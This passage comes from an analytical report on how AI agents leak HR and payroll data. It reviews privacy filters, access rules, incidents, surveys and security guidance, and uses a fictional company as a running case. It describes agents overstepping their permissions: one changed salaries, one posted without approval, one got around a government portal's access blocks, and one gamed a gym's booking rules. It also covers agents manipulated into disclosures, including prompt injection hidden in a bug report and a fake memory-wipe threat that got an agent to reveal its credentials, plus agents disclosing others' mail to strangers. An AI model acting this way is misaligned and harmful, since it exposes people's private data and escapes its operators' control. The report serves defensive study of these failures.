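DeepSeek-R1 still leaked in 36 cases. In 18, it found the sensitive flow but wrongly allowed it. In 11, it made the right decision but disclosed the information anyway. It missed the flow in three, and the other four were mostly due to unreliable scoring. A separate program that removed whatever the checker rejected could prevent many of those 11 leaks, which is a good reason to put this step outside the agent. GPT-4o's leakage rose from 8.3% to 11.4% when it did not have to write out its judgements, and fell to 4.3% when the researchers supplied the correct list of flows.

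Wang and colleagues tested the checker in three positions, using OpenAI's o3 with working Gmail and Notion tools. Without the checker, o3 leaked in 26.3% of cases. The rate fell to 8.0% with the checker in the agent's main instructions, 8.7% in the email tool's description, and 5.3% as a separate tool that had to approve each message. When two agents wrote to each other, the separate tool did slightly worse than the other two positions, so its advantage may be due to chance. A separate checker can reliably stop leaks when the agent misjudges only if the email system itself blocks any message without approval.

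If PrivacyChecker is given the requester's verified role, it can probably decide the first three requests correctly, including the one involving the shared channel. It can't verify the payroll officer's stated purpose. It might fail to detect that only one woman does the job and allow the average by sex. To catch the analyst, it would need access to both averages and would have to infer what they reveal together, which the test did not cover.

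### The independent test in PiSAs

Gupta and colleagues tested PrivacyChecker independently in PiSAs. They also tested a small model that rewrites text to remove private details, from *Privasis* by Kim, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026).

Kim and colleagues generated 1.4 million invented records, about 5% of them about employment and HR. They used these to make training examples, each containing a record, an instruction and a cleaned version. The instruction could be to delete a detail or make it vaguer, such as changing "March 3rd" to "early March". A 4-billion-parameter model trained on these examples fully cleaned 72.5% of the records in the ordinary test set, slightly more than o3 (70.3%). On a harder set, it fully cleaned only 12.4%, compared with 13.1% for GPT-5.

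PrivacyChecker and Privasis both cut GPT-5.6 Sol's violation rate in PiSAs from 24.8% to about 6%. But completeness, the share of necessary facts the agent gathered, fell from 97.0% to 77.9% with PrivacyChecker and to 74.6% with Privasis.

This comparison probably exaggerates both the benefits and the drawbacks, because Gupta and colleagues tested the filters on a sample of the scenarios. They report a separate run without a filter on 36 scenarios from all nine types of task.

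| GPT-5.6 Sol with a strong privacy instruction | Violations | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, main results | 24.8% | 97.0% |
| No filter, 36 scenarios | 6.5% | 81.4% |
| PrivacyChecker, sample of scenarios | 6.2% | 77.9% |
| Privasis, sample of scenarios | 5.9% | 74.6% |

The percentages in the filter tests are consistent with 36 scenarios run three times each, so the samples may well be the same. If they are, the filters barely changed the number of violations, and they lowered completeness by about 4 and 7 percentage points. PrivacyChecker had a somewhat larger effect when the agent had no privacy instruction, cutting violations from 20.0% to 16.1% without lowering completeness. These results support output filters much less strongly than the main figures do. A new test of all the scenarios with and without each filter would show each filter's actual effect.

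Gupta and colleagues also tested systems in which each user has a separate agent, and there the filters did not reduce how often information reached the wrong user. Ostrey therefore shouldn't expect a filter to replace the audience rule.

In the PiSAs setup, Privasis removes details that a task doesn't need, so it has the same difficulty with Ostrey's requests as AirGapAgent. It could strip sick leave from the manager's pay-review list. But it would need an instruction based on the curious employee's role to refuse him, and it would have no reason to remove one of the analyst's averages.

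### What a formal guarantee covers

An exact check by ordinary code can offer a guarantee that a language model can't. Bhatt and colleagues say their audience rule provably protects confidentiality. If everyone in a conversation may read every document that reaches the model, the answer can't reveal a document to someone who lacks permission to read it. This holds even for paraphrases, which output filters often miss.

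Costa and colleagues prove a narrower guarantee for FIDES, called explicit secrecy, which means that labelled data can't flow directly to anyone its label excludes. A person might still learn something from which tools the agent chose to call. The researchers decided against a stronger guarantee because it would have blocked almost every outward action after the agent read anything confidential.

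Neither guarantee covers mistakes in the permissions or labels. If someone at Ostrey accidentally makes an HR folder readable by all staff, the audience rule will let the assistant quote it in any staff channel. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that access lists can be wrong, and Kolhe recommends reviewing them continuously. AgentDojo had no labels, so Costa and colleagues had to add them. They suggest that an email's permitted readers could be its sender and recipients. This is a sensible default, but if a manager emailed someone's salary to the whole company by mistake, the label would let the assistant repeat it to anyone there.

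A filter that relies on a language model can fail even with perfect rules. Gupta and colleagues gave Privasis exact instructions on what to remove from each scenario. When the agent itself had no privacy instruction, 10.3% of the forbidden facts still got through. A correct access rule would have blocked them all if each fact had its own label.

The payroll is easy to label because a single rule can cover all 600 pay records. In emails and interview notes, a person or another model has to find each salary and decide who may read it, and the code will enforce that decision even if it is wrong.

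## Incidents, company surveys and security guidance from real deployments

Companies have little reason to publicise their agents' mistakes, so the public record is incomplete. It consists of a few product faults, some press reports, tests that companies chose to describe, and demonstrations by people trying to make an agent fail. Such cases can show that a failure occurs outside a benchmark, but not how often it occurs.

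Sorting the cases by cause is useful because each cause has a different remedy. If an agent had rights it didn't need, the company should remove them. If a control broke, someone has to repair it and find out why nobody noticed. If the permissions were right and the disclosure was still wrong, the company needs to decide who may know what, and then add a guardrail.

### Permissions that were too broad

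In 2025, the security team at ServiceNow, a workplace software company, tested an agent designed for routine HR requests and talked it into changing employees' salaries, according to *ServiceNow Limits AI Agent Access After Salary Glitch* (Cross, 2026). Pat Casey, the company's chief technology officer, described the test in an interview with Analytics India Magazine. The agent could call a function that wrote to the pay database, although nobody meant it to use that function.

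Cross calls this a permissions gap, not a failure of the model. It was arguably both, since a model with better judgement would have refused. Removing the function is still the more reliable fix, because an agent that answers questions about annual leave does not need it. Ostrey's assistant is a harder case, since correcting a payslip may mean changing a figure. Ostrey could let the assistant prepare the change and have the database accept it only after a second payroll officer approves.

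In another test, the security firm Invariant Labs published a bug report with instructions hidden among the technical details, according to BBC's *How to stop AI agents going rogue*. An agent that was supposed to fix the bugs followed the hidden instructions and released salary information. This happened in a test environment, so no real salaries got out. The prompt injection worked only because the agent could read salaries, which it presumably didn't need to do to fix bugs.

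An incident at Meta is harder to classify. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* recounts the story, which The Information first reported. An engineer asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague had an AI agent analyse it. The agent posted an answer without permission. When an employee followed the advice, a large amount of company data became visible for more than two hours to engineers who had no right to see it. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating, "Sev 1", but told The Guardian that "no user data was mishandled".

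In a data exposure at Meta, the only thing an AI agent reportedly did without approval was post a reply, which a person then acted on. OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), an entry in a public incident database, has an AI-written summary that describes the agent as "rogue", which doesn't fit well. Nik Kairinos, who runs an AI safety company, told ITPro that the agent needed no privileged access, only a human who trusted its output. Restricting what the agent could read would therefore not have helped, but having a second person check the change before it took effect might have.

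### Controls that failed

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that reads a user's emails, documents and chats. Companies can label an email confidential and set a rule that Copilot must not process it. In early 2026 a fault in Copilot Chat stopped this rule from working for emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* dates the first sign of the problem to 21 January. Microsoft has since changed the configuration for customers worldwide.

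Microsoft told ITPro that the fault gave nobody access to information "they weren't already authorized to see". This is probably true, since the user had written the emails. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* argues that the user's clearance did not matter, because their company had forbidden the AI system to read the emails at all.

TechRepublic has the stronger argument. Suppose an HR manager at Ostrey has an unsent draft about a colleague's redundancy, and she asks an assistant to write a cheerful team update. She is allowed to read the draft but the team is not, and the label is partly meant to keep the draft out of anything the assistant writes for other people. ITPro reported no case in which labelled content reached other people this way. *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026),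 an entry in the OECD's database, lists the fault as having led to privacy breaches, but it too is an AI-written summary, and it identifies no recipient who should not have seen an email.

The fault shows the risk of relying on a single early control. Keeping protected data away from the model is the strongest protection while it works, but a customer with correct settings had no obvious way to tell that it had stopped working. Ostrey could test for this with little effort by putting a labelled email containing an invented salary in every type of folder and checking each week that the assistant can't find it.

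An instruction failed to stop an AI agent from disclosing its credentials in a demonstration by the mathematician Hannah Fry. Human Resources Director's *An AI agent gave out confidential information to save itself* (2026) describes how Fry and the software engineer Brendan Maginnis gave an agent called Cass an email account, social media accounts and a payment card for about two weeks. In a WhatsApp group, they introduced an engineer named George and told Cass not to share anything sensitive with him. George, who was really Fry on another phone number, claimed that Cass's memory was about to be wiped and that only a full disclosure could restore it. Cass gave him its usernames, passwords and API keys (codes that let one program use another), and then posted them on a public website.

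The headline attributes this to self-preservation, but the story fits equally well with an agent following what looked like a recovery procedure, and one conversation isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. The clearer problem is that Cass could read its own passwords, and the only protection was a sentence instructing it to keep them from George. OpenAI recommends storing credentials in a separate service, outside the text the model works from. The service could then log in on the agent's behalf, so the agent would have no password to reveal. Ostrey can't do the same with every salary, because the assistant needs to read some of them to answer questions.

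Access blocks on websites can also fail. According to Dynamic Business' *Six operational guardrails every business needs before handing tasks to AI agents*, Australia's prime minister said that in June 2026 an OpenAI research agent got around the blocks on a government portal for Medicare statistics. OpenAI told the government in September. The agent was an internal tool, not a product, but about three months is a long time for the data's owner not to know about the incident.

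### Disclosures that the permissions allowed

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) report the closest field evidence to the curious employee's request in *Agents of Chaos*. They gave six agents email accounts, lasting memory, a chat server and almost unrestricted control of their own virtual machines. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, but other people could also write to it. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave.

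One researcher, who did not own the agent he was talking to, accused it of a privacy breach, and it apologised. He then said time was running out and asked for a table of all recent emails, explaining that it would be faster to filter from a list. The agent sent him the senders and subject lines of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him. When he asked for the text as well, it sent the contents of nine emails that had nothing to do with him.

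In another test, the researchers invented an owner for the agent and planted his social security number, bank account number and medical details in ordinary emails, such as one about returning shoes. The agent refused a direct request for the social security number, but when a stranger asked for the whole email, it sent everything, including the number.

A curious employee at Ostrey could try the same thing. If the assistant refused to tell him a colleague's salary, he could ask for the email in which HR confirmed her pay rise. A guardrail that looks for the word "salary" in the request would miss this, so the check has to cover what the assistant is about to send.

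The agents were much better at refusing requests that looked like attacks. One rejected more than 14 variations on fake system commands. Another would not forge an email's sender, even when a researcher called it a harmless exercise. The agent that gave away the bank account number later refused to alter it in the stored email, although it had the technical means. Shapira and colleagues suggest that the agents went along with requests that seemed harmless. Handing over an email looks like ordinary office help, so an agent might do that and still refuse to edit a bank account number, which looks like fraud.

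An agent could also leak private information while refusing a request. When a researcher asked one of the Claude agents to arrange a meeting with its owner, the agent treated the request as suspicious and declined, but gave out the owner's private email address. Another agent announced that it would reply "silently via email only", then posted that reply in a public channel.

Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate failure rates. The participants were trying to break the agents, and the researchers did not record every failed attempt. The agents also lacked a basic control, a limit to the requester's permissions. The strangers had no right to read the owners' mail, so an agent under that limit would have found nothing to send. But an assistant that answers outsiders on its owner's behalf needs to read some of the owner's mail, and permissions can't determine which parts it should pass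 on.

*SPILLage* (2026) tested three commercial web-browsing agents, with no attacker involved, by giving each one ten shopping requests that included personal background. Brave AI Browsing and ChatGPT Atlas used only what the task required. Perplexity Comet put health and lifestyle details into an Amazon search, and it pasted an entire forwarded email, including someone's history of trauma, into the search box of a psychology website. Ten prompts are too few to rank the products, and all three have probably changed since the test. The results do confirm that the oversharing seen in benchmarks also occurs in a commercial product.

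*Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) searched a much larger sample, 44,588 posts by 10,659 agents, for personal information about the agents' owners. It found some in 6,220 posts (14.0%), and 34.6% of the agents had written at least one such post. These figures exclude anything already in the agent's own profile. An AI model classified the posts, so some may be misclassified, and an agent may have invented details about its owner.

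The owners may also have wanted some of these posts. To check, the researchers classified the tone of the posts and found that 47.4% of those with a disclosure were negative or mocking towards the owner. Few people would ask for that, although tone is weak evidence about consent. An HR assistant doesn't write for social media, so Ostrey can't use the 14% figure to estimate its own risk. The figure does suggest that an agent free to choose its subject will often talk about the people whose data it holds.

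The same cause can produce harmful actions. Dynamic Business describes a case from August 2026 in which an AI assistant changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse the removal. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (ACSC) calls such behaviour specification gaming, where an agent reaches the stated goal in a way the user would not have accepted. The gym's system evidently allowed the changes, although its staff would probably have refused a person who asked for the same thing at the front desk.

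### What the company surveys measured

Surveys might be a better guide to frequency than single incidents. SailPoint's *AI agents* (2025) is the most quoted. The survey firm Dimensional Research questioned 353 people with security responsibilities at companies of at least 1,000 employees, and offered them a token payment. Among other things, it asked which actions their company's agents had performed "beyond its intended scope".

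| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Accessed unintended systems | 39% |
| Accessed inappropriate data | 33% |
| Allowed someone to download inappropriate data | 32% |
| Shared inappropriate data | 31% |
| Used the internet | 26% |
| Revealed access credentials | 23% |
| Ordered something | 16% |
| Never performed an unintended action | 20% |

SailPoint sells software that manages the identities and permissions of people and machines, and its wording tends to make the results sound more alarming. It reports that 80% of companies have had agents take unintended actions "of accessing and sharing inappropriate data". The 80% is everyone who did not choose "never", including any company whose agent did nothing worse than use the internet unexpectedly. SailPoint also states that 38% of respondents reported incidents involving internal bad actors. But the question asked what makes agents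 a security risk, and the 38% who chose "can be used by an internal bad actor" were giving an opinion about what could happen.

It is also unclear whether everyone in SailPoint's survey answered the question about unintended actions, or only the 82% who said their company used agents. If only the 82% answered, the 33% who reported inappropriate access would be 27% of all respondents (0.82 × 33%). The question also had no "I don't know" option, though many respondents probably didn't know. When asked whether their company could track every piece of data an agent accesses, 34% said no and 14% did not know. Respondents without such records may have missed incidents or guessed.

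The survey is reasonable evidence that many security staff believe their agents have opened or shared something they should not have. It can't show how often this happens, or whether the cause was a bad permission or bad judgement. A "yes" could mean one minor lapse or a hundred serious ones, and "inappropriate data" could mean a salary or a file in the wrong folder.

Some employees also build agents themselves. *Employee-built AI agents have access to HR data, report finds* (Tilo, 2026) covers a September 2026 survey of more than 1,100 full-time workers by Clutch, which runs a directory of business services. Of these workers, 64% had tried to build an agent, and 95% of those had succeeded. Of those who succeeded, 49% said their agent had access to employee or HR data, which would be about 30% of everyone surveyed (0.64 × 0.95 × 0.49).

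That seems high for workers in general, so the sample may lean towards people who are keen on AI. "Employee or HR data" could also mean a staff directory. More relevant to disclosure, 49% of employees said their agent had sent something it shouldn't have, such as an email. Since 70% complained of inaccurate or misleading output, some of those messages may have been inaccurate rather than confidential. Even so, an HR department that has carefully restricted its official assistant may find that a manager has connected her own agent to a spreadsheet of her team's pay.

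The headline of *88% of UK firms have had an "agentic security incident"* (Kelly, 2026) pairs that figure with a warning from ServiceNow, which sells a product for overseeing agents, that more incidents will come. The 88% is the broadest figure and the hardest to use, because an "agentic security incident" could be anything from a stolen credential to a leaked salary. It can't be compared with SailPoint's 80% or used to estimate how many assistants disclose too much.

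### What the guidance agrees on

Governments, vendors and universities now publish advice on running agents. The main government text is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It came out on 1 May 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, and recommends starting with lower-risk tasks. It covers risks from agents' own behaviour as well as from attackers, as NCSC-NZ's *Joint Guidance* explains. The agencies also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent, or whether the company could drop the task.

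Stanford's *Know Your Risks* sorts AI systems into three risk levels before anyone may deploy them. The highest level includes HR functions, medical diagnosis aids and admissions screening. A system at that level needs human oversight, an assessment of its data risks, a yearly review and a tested way to switch it off.

OpenAI's advice on agent security starts from what it calls the effective blast radius, the harm an agent could still do after every enforced control has worked. Ostrey's assistant can reach 600 pay records. If its tools return only one record per correction ticket, and no message can leave the company without approval, the blast radius is much smaller, though it still includes a wrong answer in the staff chat.

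The table compares the advice. The middle column combines the joint guidance with the ACSC's own recommendations, as Dynamic Business summarises them.

| Subject | OpenAI | Australian and joint guidance | Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Short-lived credentials for one task | No broad or unrestricted access | Least privilege, down to single records |
| Limits outside the model | Rules enforced at the affected system | Strict privilege controls | Lists of allowed tools, and sandboxes |
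| Human approval | Before sending funds, changing records or contacting customers | Especially when third parties are involved | For external messages, spending, deletions, changes to official records and more |
| Records | Who asked, what the agent did, where data went and what changed | Monitoring for unusual patterns | Logs of tool calls and actions |

The agreement is substantial, and the incidents mostly support it. Narrower access would have prevented the ServiceNow salary changes, and an approval step could have saved the other customer's place on the gym's waiting list. OpenAI also distinguishes enforced controls from advisory ones, such as a second model that reviews a message. It says an advisory check should never be the only protection against something that must not happen. By that principle, a model that reviews outgoing messages can supplement the access rule on Ostrey's payroll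 but can't replace it.

OpenAI adds that a company should test tools in combination. Reading sensitive data may be acceptable, and so may sending external email, but an agent that can do both could disclose the data. This advice is useful for Ostrey because people usually approve tools one at a time. If the IT department gave the assistant an email tool in March and payroll access in June, each approval could look harmless.

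Permissions and instructions also change over time. Cross reports that Casey wants companies to treat a new prompt, model or tool like any other change to important software, with a record of each version, documented tests and formal approval. Stanford requires teams to reclassify a system when its capabilities change.

The ACSC's advice to start small and use agents for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks is awkward for an HR assistant because it would exclude payroll altogether. Ostrey could begin with questions about holidays and expenses and add pay only when it had evidence that the agent's limits worked. Waiting would cause little inconvenience, since a payroll officer can already correct a payslip without an agent.

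The US standards agency NIST has given companies less guidance. Its AI Agent Standards Initiative, announced in February 2026, prioritises agent identity, authorisation and security, according to Shapira and colleagues. In an earlier paper, NIST asked industry for answers on combined data, such as the analyst's two averages, but did not offer its own.

### Who decides what staff may know

The guidance covers disclosure norms in much less detail. OpenAI wants each access request to establish who is acting, on whose behalf and for what purpose, and whether the action stays within policy. But it doesn't explain who should write a policy on, for example, whether a manager may see her team's salaries while "thinking ahead" to a pay review. The checklist at the end asks for an owner accountable for each agent's mistakes, but doesn't define what counts as a mistake.

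Stanford requires the team behind a high-risk system to tell the data's owner how it proposes to use the data and about any material change. Informing an owner such as the head of HR is weaker than asking her to decide who may receive what. Stanford's closest thing to a norm is its advice that users avoid entering data about others "that you wouldn't want them to input about you". Applied to pay, this advice would give different answers for different employees, since some people are happy to tell colleagues what they earn.

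As Dynamic Business summarises it, guidance from Australia's National AI Centre goes furthest on responsibility. It advises companies to appoint a senior leader for AI, write an AI policy, name a person accountable for each AI system and keep a register of all their systems. The ACSC's guide for small businesses adds a policy on what staff may not upload to AI tools. These rules control what goes into a system, whereas Ostrey's five requests concern what it outputs and to whom.

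The lists of actions that need approval have the same gap. Stanford's list covers external communications, changes to permissions, publishing, spending, deletions, software deployments and updates to official records. None of these would apply if the assistant told the curious employee what his colleague earns in a private chat inside the company. Cross similarly describes ServiceNow's low-risk agents as those that retrieve information and its high-risk agents as those that change it, although he also counts work with sensitive employee data as higher risk. A company that considered only whether an agent retrieves or changes information would wrongly classify an assistant that can read every salary as low risk. OpenAI points out that although reading sensitive data changes nothing in a system, a disclosure cannot always be undone.

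The people who set up agents are often not the people who know the norms. In SailPoint's survey, 35% of respondents said that agents, unlike human staff, get access without approval from teams outside IT. IT departments had usually been told what data the agents could reach (71%), but compliance teams (47%) and legal teams (39%) were told much less often. Only 44% of companies had any policy on governing agents. SailPoint has an interest in the results, but respondents had less reason to exaggerate here than when counting incidents, since most of them worked in IT.

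The gap is understandable, because security agencies can recommend short-lived credentials to every company, but the right rule for pay differs between a unionised pump factory in Spain and a sales office in Texas. The guidance could at least include advice to appoint someone to write the rule. At Ostrey this would naturally be the head of HR, with legal advice, and the IT department would then code whatever parts of it they could.

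### What to record

OpenAI recommends logging who started the work, which agent and task were involved, the relevant policy, the tool and destination, any approval, and the result. At Ostrey, the log might contain these entries for the payroll officer's two lookups:

| Field | Payslip correction | Neighbour's pay |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | Payroll officer | The same officer |
| Task | Correction ticket for Omar | None |
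| Record and field | Omar, base salary | Her neighbour, base salary |
| Destination | Private chat | Private chat |
| Decision | Allowed by role and ticket | Allowed by role |
| Result | Payslip corrected | No change to any record |

If Ostrey's access rules don't yet require a ticket, the system will allow both lookups. A reviewer can still easily find the second by searching the log for lookups that had no ticket and led to no change. Some of these will have an innocent explanation that the officer can give when asked, such as an employee who phoned with a question.

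The analyst is harder to catch, because each of her requests is permitted. A short program could search the log for pairs of averages about groups that differ by one person, whoever asked for them. It would detect the pair only after she had the second average, so it would work better as a deterrent than as a barrier. Telling staff that the log exists would help. Similarly, Norwegians searched the public tax list less once others could see who had looked.

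A log can itself leak confidential data. OpenAI advises keeping references and decisions while minimising content, since prompts and retrieved data create their own privacy obligations. The entry above records that the assistant disclosed Omar's base salary, but it omits the amount. If the log included the amount, everyone in the security team could read payroll data.

When something goes wrong, OpenAI treats stopping the agent and revoking its authority as separate jobs. An agent that has been switched off may have already passed a valid token to another program, and cancelling a token doesn't halt work already under way. Ostrey would need to do both and then use the log to find out who received what, though none of this would undo the disclosure of a salary that somebody has already read.

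Donnchadh Casey, who runs the AI security company CalypsoAI, told the BBC that companies should shut off an agent's access when its job ends, as they do when an employee leaves. Otherwise, a forgotten pay-review assistant could keep its access to the payroll for years.

### When to ask a person, and what it costs

An agent can't be relied on to know when it should ask a person. Shapira and colleagues judged that their agents could carry out defined tasks but did not reliably recognise when to defer to their owners. Two of the agents received the same request to move a file. One refused and the other complied. The one that complied asked its owner which of them had been right only after the two agents later compared what they had done. Wherever possible, the company should therefore set the trigger for asking a person as a rule outside the model, such as "no ticket" or "fewer than five people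 in the group". The agent's own doubts can be an extra reason to ask.

An easy way to require approval is to let the agent draft messages but not send them. Igor Epshteyn, the head of a software company, recommends this in Clutch's report, and it keeps most of the time saved. It works only if the person reads the draft and knows what the recipient is allowed to see. OpenAI recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect, the resource and the destination. "Send Omar's salary to Leah?" is a better question than "Allow the assistant to use email?" because almost anyone can see what is wrong with the proposed message.

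Requiring too many approvals can cancel out the staff time an assistant saves. Suppose Ostrey's assistant handles 1,000 requests a week and a person needs two minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take more than 33 hours a week, which is nearly a full-time job.

Now suppose that 10 of the 1,000 requests are improper, and that an automatic check catches nine of them but also stops 5% of the proper ones. It would send about 59 requests to a person, which takes about two hours:

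- improper requests stopped = 0.9 × 10 = 9
- proper requests stopped = 0.05 × 990 ≈ 50

About 85% of the cases the reviewer sees (50 out of 59) would be legitimate, so she might start approving them without reading, even though two hours a week is manageable. Halving the false alarms would do more to keep her attentive than catching the tenth improper request.

Some in the industry doubt that people can keep up with agents at all. David Sancho of the security company Trend Micro told the BBC that no company could add enough people to match the agents' workload, and suggested another layer of AI to screen what goes in and out. *Top ServiceNow exec on clients delivering 'life-changing' results with AI agents* (Burleigh, 2026) reports a similar claim by Paul Fipps, a ServiceNow executive, that some clients "can't rely on humans" to keep agents in check. Both men work for companies that sell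 automated protection. They are right that people can't check everything, but the calculation for Ostrey suggests that one person can handle the exceptions at a company of 600 people.

OpenAI warns that controls which obstruct legitimate work also push users towards less governed tools. Dynamic Business cites a University of Melbourne and KPMG study in which 48% of Australian employees who use AI admitted using it in ways that break company policy, including uploading sensitive information to free tools. If Ostrey's assistant makes a manager wait two days for her own team's salaries, she may paste last year's spreadsheet into a chatbot that the company doesn't control.

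A refusal should therefore include a next step. OpenAI recommends that operators be able to see which limit stopped a task and what evidence would justify an exception. The assistant could tell the payroll officer that it needs a correction ticket and link to the form. It should be more careful with the curious employee, since an explanation such as "her pay is above your grade" would itself reveal something about her pay. If HR approves the same kind of exception every week, HR should change the rule so that people no longer have to ask.
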